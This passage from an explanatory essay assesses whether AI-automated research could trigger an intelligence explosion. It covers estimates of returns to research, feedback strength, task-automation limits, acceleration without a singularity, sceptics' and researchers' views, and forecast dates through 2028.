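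Some of the efficiency gains in the last column are more believable than others. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. So there is a precedent for a 370-fold gain but not for a billionfold one. Chan and colleagues point out that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches computational and physical limits. If λ and β are close, the loop might reach those limits before speeding up much.

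### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r from historical data by comparing how fast software improved in a field with how fast research effort grew. Tadepalli collects the published estimates, including those from Ho and Whitfill (2025), Davidson and Houlden (2025), and Erdil and colleagues (2024).

| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
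| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | none given | 1–4 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the efficiency of running finished models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below 1. The figure for language models is the most relevant and the highest. It is also the one that growing compute is most likely to have inflated, because some of the best-known improvements to language models work well only in large training runs.

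Measuring research effort by counting published authors can also distort estimates of r, because ideas also come from neighbouring fields. Suppose the number of authors in a narrow field grew tenfold, while the wider community that supplied its ideas grew only fivefold. An estimate based on the narrow field would overstate the growth in research effort and so understate r. Using the wider community instead would raise an estimate of 0.9 to about 1.3, implying a loop that speeds up rather than slows down.

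Most estimates also measure how much less compute it takes to train a model of a given ability. But the number of agents a company can run depends on how much compute it takes to run a finished model. Chan and colleagues note that nobody knows how similar the returns to research are for training efficiency and running efficiency. Most estimates also leave out post-training and the software around a model, so the true value of r could be higher.

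Even a perfect estimate would come from the wrong conditions, because economists have tested this type of model on growth of a few percent a year, whereas in an intelligence explosion the software might double every few weeks.

### How strong is the feedback now?

The condition r > 1 applies only once agents do all the research. While people still do part of it, doubling software efficiency less than doubles research effort. Cunningham and colleagues extend the condition to cover this case by multiplying three numbers:

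- the returns to research;
- the percentage by which research effort rises when models become 1% more capable;
- the percentage by which models become more capable when software becomes 1% more efficient.

If the product is above 1, AI progress can accelerate without more staff or compute.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. They take r to be 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. With r at 1, the loop can sustain itself only if those 4.5 points also double research effort, so each point must raise research effort by about 15%. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents appeared. At that rate, 4.5 points raise research effort by only about half.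 The feedback is therefore about 60% as strong as it would need to be, though they think it has been getting stronger.

Feedback below the threshold can still speed up progress a great deal. If s is the strength of the feedback as a fraction of the threshold, and the other research inputs keep growing steadily, progress eventually settles at

1 / (1 − s)

times the pace it would have without feedback. When s is 0.6, that is 2.5 times, and when s is 0.8 it is 5 times. A company whose research has doubled in speed could therefore still be well short of a loop that sustains itself.

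The conclusion that the loop is below the threshold depends heavily on how fast software efficiency is assumed to grow. Cunningham and colleagues assume that it triples each year, but they also cite a tenfold estimate that includes post-training. With that figure, r would be about 2.1 and the required gain would fall from 15% to 7% per point, so the present 9% would already be enough. But if total research inputs are now growing much faster than threefold a year, r is lower and the required gain is higher. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. The 9% comes from people's own estimates of their productivity, which are often wrong. In a note published by METR, two members of the team call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

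Naam estimates that the feedback must become five to ten times stronger. That is much more pessimistic, since going from 9% to 15% is an increase of only about 1.7 times. If 15% is the right threshold, his estimate implies that each point on the index currently raises research effort by only 1.5% to 3%. That would fit his view that benchmark scores greatly exaggerate how much agents can do in real work.

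Even if the loop crosses the threshold, it might not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model-building more than others, which could produce what they call growth spurts. By Amdahl's law, if two training processes use equal resources and agents make one 100 times as efficient but can't improve the other, training as a whole becomes only 1.98 times as efficient. Some parts also have limited room to improve. A kernel that already runs at half of a chip's theoretical maximum speed can become at most twice as fast.

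An acceleration could also stay narrow. Agents might keep getting better at optimising algorithms, which is all the loop needs, without improving as quickly at work where success is harder to check. AI research would then speed up, with much less effect on the rest of the economy.

Feedback can also pass between companies, through published papers, departing staff and products that rivals can study. Suppose two similar companies each have internal feedback at 0.6 of the threshold, and each company's improvements also help the other at 0.5 of the threshold. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they could, because their combined feedback is 1.1 times the threshold. Someone studying only one company could therefore conclude that the loop is too weak when the industry has already crossed the threshold. Secrecy would weaken this feedback, and a company with a large lead gains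 less from its rivals.

### Why more agents may not be enough

The basic model treats research effort as a single quantity, so enough poor researchers can always replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli objects that, by this logic, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

His own model therefore separates two kinds of improvement. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work each chip does on those tasks. The tasks depend on one another, so research slows down if any of them lag behind. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, then even an unlimited number of agents can raise research output to at most

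(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

times what the human staff could achieve without AI. Here σ measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little work on another. With σ at 0.61, the limit is about 6 times when AI can do half of the tasks and about 370 times when it can do 90%. Efficiency gains alone therefore stall on the tasks that still need people.

Capability gains alone stall for a different reason. If AI learns to do 90% of the tasks instead of half, but the company can't run more agents, it has to spread the same agents over more tasks. An intelligence explosion requires both kinds of improvement to be fast enough.

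Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizon. He assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. He calculates from the lengths of 96 METR tasks that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do. If people had 100 hours of work left, one doubling would reduce that to 40 hours and the next to 16.

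This makes capability look like the easier condition to meet. Its returns are estimated at 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22, and anything above 1 is enough. Efficiency barely passes at 1.07, because it has grown about 2.5-fold a year while the number of researchers grew about 2.4-fold. Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing inputs from ranges he chose to cover the published evidence. Efficiency passed in 56% of them, capability in 85% and both in 49%. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on his choice of ranges.

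The simulations are more useful for showing that efficiency growth is the input that matters most. An explosion occurred in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency growth and in none of the fifth with the slowest. Learning its true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning all the other inputs together. Yet the four estimates that Tadepalli combines range from about 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues' result depends on a similar quantity, although they define efficiency by training and Tadepalli mainly by the cost of running models.

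The capability result is probably less certain than 85% suggests, because the time a task takes is a poor guide to some kinds of difficulty. A research director might decide in ten minutes which of two projects to fund. Under Tadepalli's method, that decision has counted as automated since AI's time horizon passed ten minutes, even if no AI can make it well. Tadepalli's model can also understate AI's effect. If AI became much better than any person at choosing research directions, the model would treat this only as an efficiency gain on one task.

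### Acceleration without a singularity

In the basic model, any r above 1 makes efficiency rise to infinity by a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "intelligence explosion" only for this case. Ord shows that growth can keep accelerating without efficiency becoming infinite by any date.

Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes three quarters as long as the one before. The total time is

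12 × (1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + …) = 48 months,

so an infinite number of doublings would fit into four years. Now suppose the doublings take 12 months, then 6, 4, 3 and so on, with the nth taking 12/n months. Growth still gets faster all the time and eventually overtakes any exponential. But the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no upper limit, so efficiency never becomes infinite.

The standard equation cannot represent this possibility because it always raises A to a fixed power. Ord's example is a quantity A that grows at the rate A log A, where log is the natural logarithm. Starting from 2, A reaches about 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three, but it is still finite at every later time.

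Nobody expects real software to become infinitely efficient, and Ord assumes that any model with a singularity stops being accurate before reaching it. The distinction still matters for forecasting. Early on, a curve that levels off can look just like one that doesn't, so if someone fits a curve with a singularity to a few years of data, the date it gives for the explosion may depend more on the choice of equation than on the data.

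Ord also notes that models based on efficiency describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence. He sees them as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also do research that makes them smarter. But they are a lower bound only if more labour keeps being useful. If AI remains unable to do some tasks, Tadepalli's limit applies and a model based only on efficiency is too optimistic.

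### Where informed people disagree

Chan's 21 co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, as well as Pachocki of OpenAI and Clark of Anthropic. Chan and colleagues conclude that there is a coherent path to an explosion driven by software alone and that existing evidence is consistent with it. They accept that AI has not yet raised productivity enough to trigger one, but think newer systems are probably getting close.

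They acknowledge that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress beyond 2028, so the loop would have to rely more on synthetic data and on problems whose answers a program can check. They cite a theoretical result that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could produce an explosion even if some tasks are hard to automate, but they acknowledge having no data on which tasks will stay hard or how much these would slow research. Their argument therefore gives more reason to take the possibility of an explosion seriously than to expect one.

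In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, AI researcher Nathan Lambert says that recursive self-improvement requires a loop that is closed, produces bigger gains each time and keeps running without losing efficiency. He accepts that models are becoming central to AI development but thinks friction will keep the loop from meeting any of these requirements.

Lambert mainly argues that agents optimise one number at a time, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. He estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in post-training lies in gaining the last 1% to 3% of performance without making the model worse at other things. He recalls that during his doctorate people had similar hopes for AutoML, software that searched automatically for better model designs, and that it never changed his job. Agents have since improved a great deal on PostTrainBench, but this is only weak evidence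 against his argument, because raising a model's score on one test is the kind of narrow task he expected them to master.

Lambert also doubts that companies can put so many agents to good use. A researcher may manage three or four agents easily and 30 or 40 with effort, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Agents can give tasks to other agents, but he expects them to run into the same problem. He adds that people will still decide who gets the most expensive resources, which he considers a small but permanent source of friction.

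He predicts that progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight. How much this differs from other forecasts depends on the scale used to measure progress. Linear progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, means that the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every few months. Such steady progress could transform research even if the loop never accelerates.

Interviews suggest that researchers' views depend partly on where they work. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Those at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvements. Academics more often saw major obstacles that would require new ideas, though one professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a doctoral student.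 Only two of the 25 clearly rejected the idea of recursive self-improvement, but 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five.

Each group had an explanation for the other's views. Company researchers said they had seen earlier objections proved wrong, while some academics admitted they had hardly thought about the question. Sceptics said that companies that depend on investors have a reason to exaggerate, and several people noted that believers are more likely to join these companies. The sample can't show how common any view is. The interviewers invited 182 people and found ten of the 25 participants through personal contacts and recommendations. They also finished the interviews before most of the progress of 2026.

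Fifteen interviewees distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones. One doctoral student said that most ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while models tend to learn what is typical. Lambert has a similar worry, but he emphasizes combining ideas more than having them.

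### Dates and their conditions

Several public forecasts cover the next two years or so, but they predict different things. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though this is a company target, not an independent estimate. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Clark put the chance of an AI system building its successor with no human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028. Chan and colleagues say some tentative extrapolations suggest that by mid-2028 AI will be able to do research projects that last months.

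That last forecast extends the trend in METR's time horizon, which Chan and colleagues say has doubled about every three months since 2024. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months in its April 2026 update. Five doublings would extend the horizon from tasks that take a person two working days to tasks that take about three months. That would take 15 months at the pace Chan and colleagues use, about 21 months at the AI Futures pace, and almost three years if the horizon doubles every seven months, as it did in METR's earlier data.

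Even where models are now on this trend is unclear. One company researcher told Field and colleagues that people could predict when models would reach a 40-hour horizon, perhaps five doublings away. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol fall on both sides of 40 hours, so models may or may not have reached it already.

Automating research by these dates also wouldn't guarantee that progress kept accelerating. If OpenAI met its target but r turned out to be 0.8, progress might jump when the automated researchers arrived and then slow down. If AI took over all of the research at the end of 2028 and Chan and colleagues' averages held, software would be improving ten times as fast by about the middle of 2030. With a similar r but heavy losses from parallel work, as in the third row of the first table, reaching that rate would take until the middle of 2033.

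The forecasts differ most in what they assume about the parts of research that have no clear score. Extrapolating the time horizon to whole projects assumes AI will improve at choosing problems, combining ideas and judging results about as fast as it does at tasks a program can grade. Lambert and many of the academics expect those skills to lag far behind. If they are right, AI will keep automating the measurable part of research as its time horizon grows, but the overall pace of research will depend more and more on the people who do the rest.
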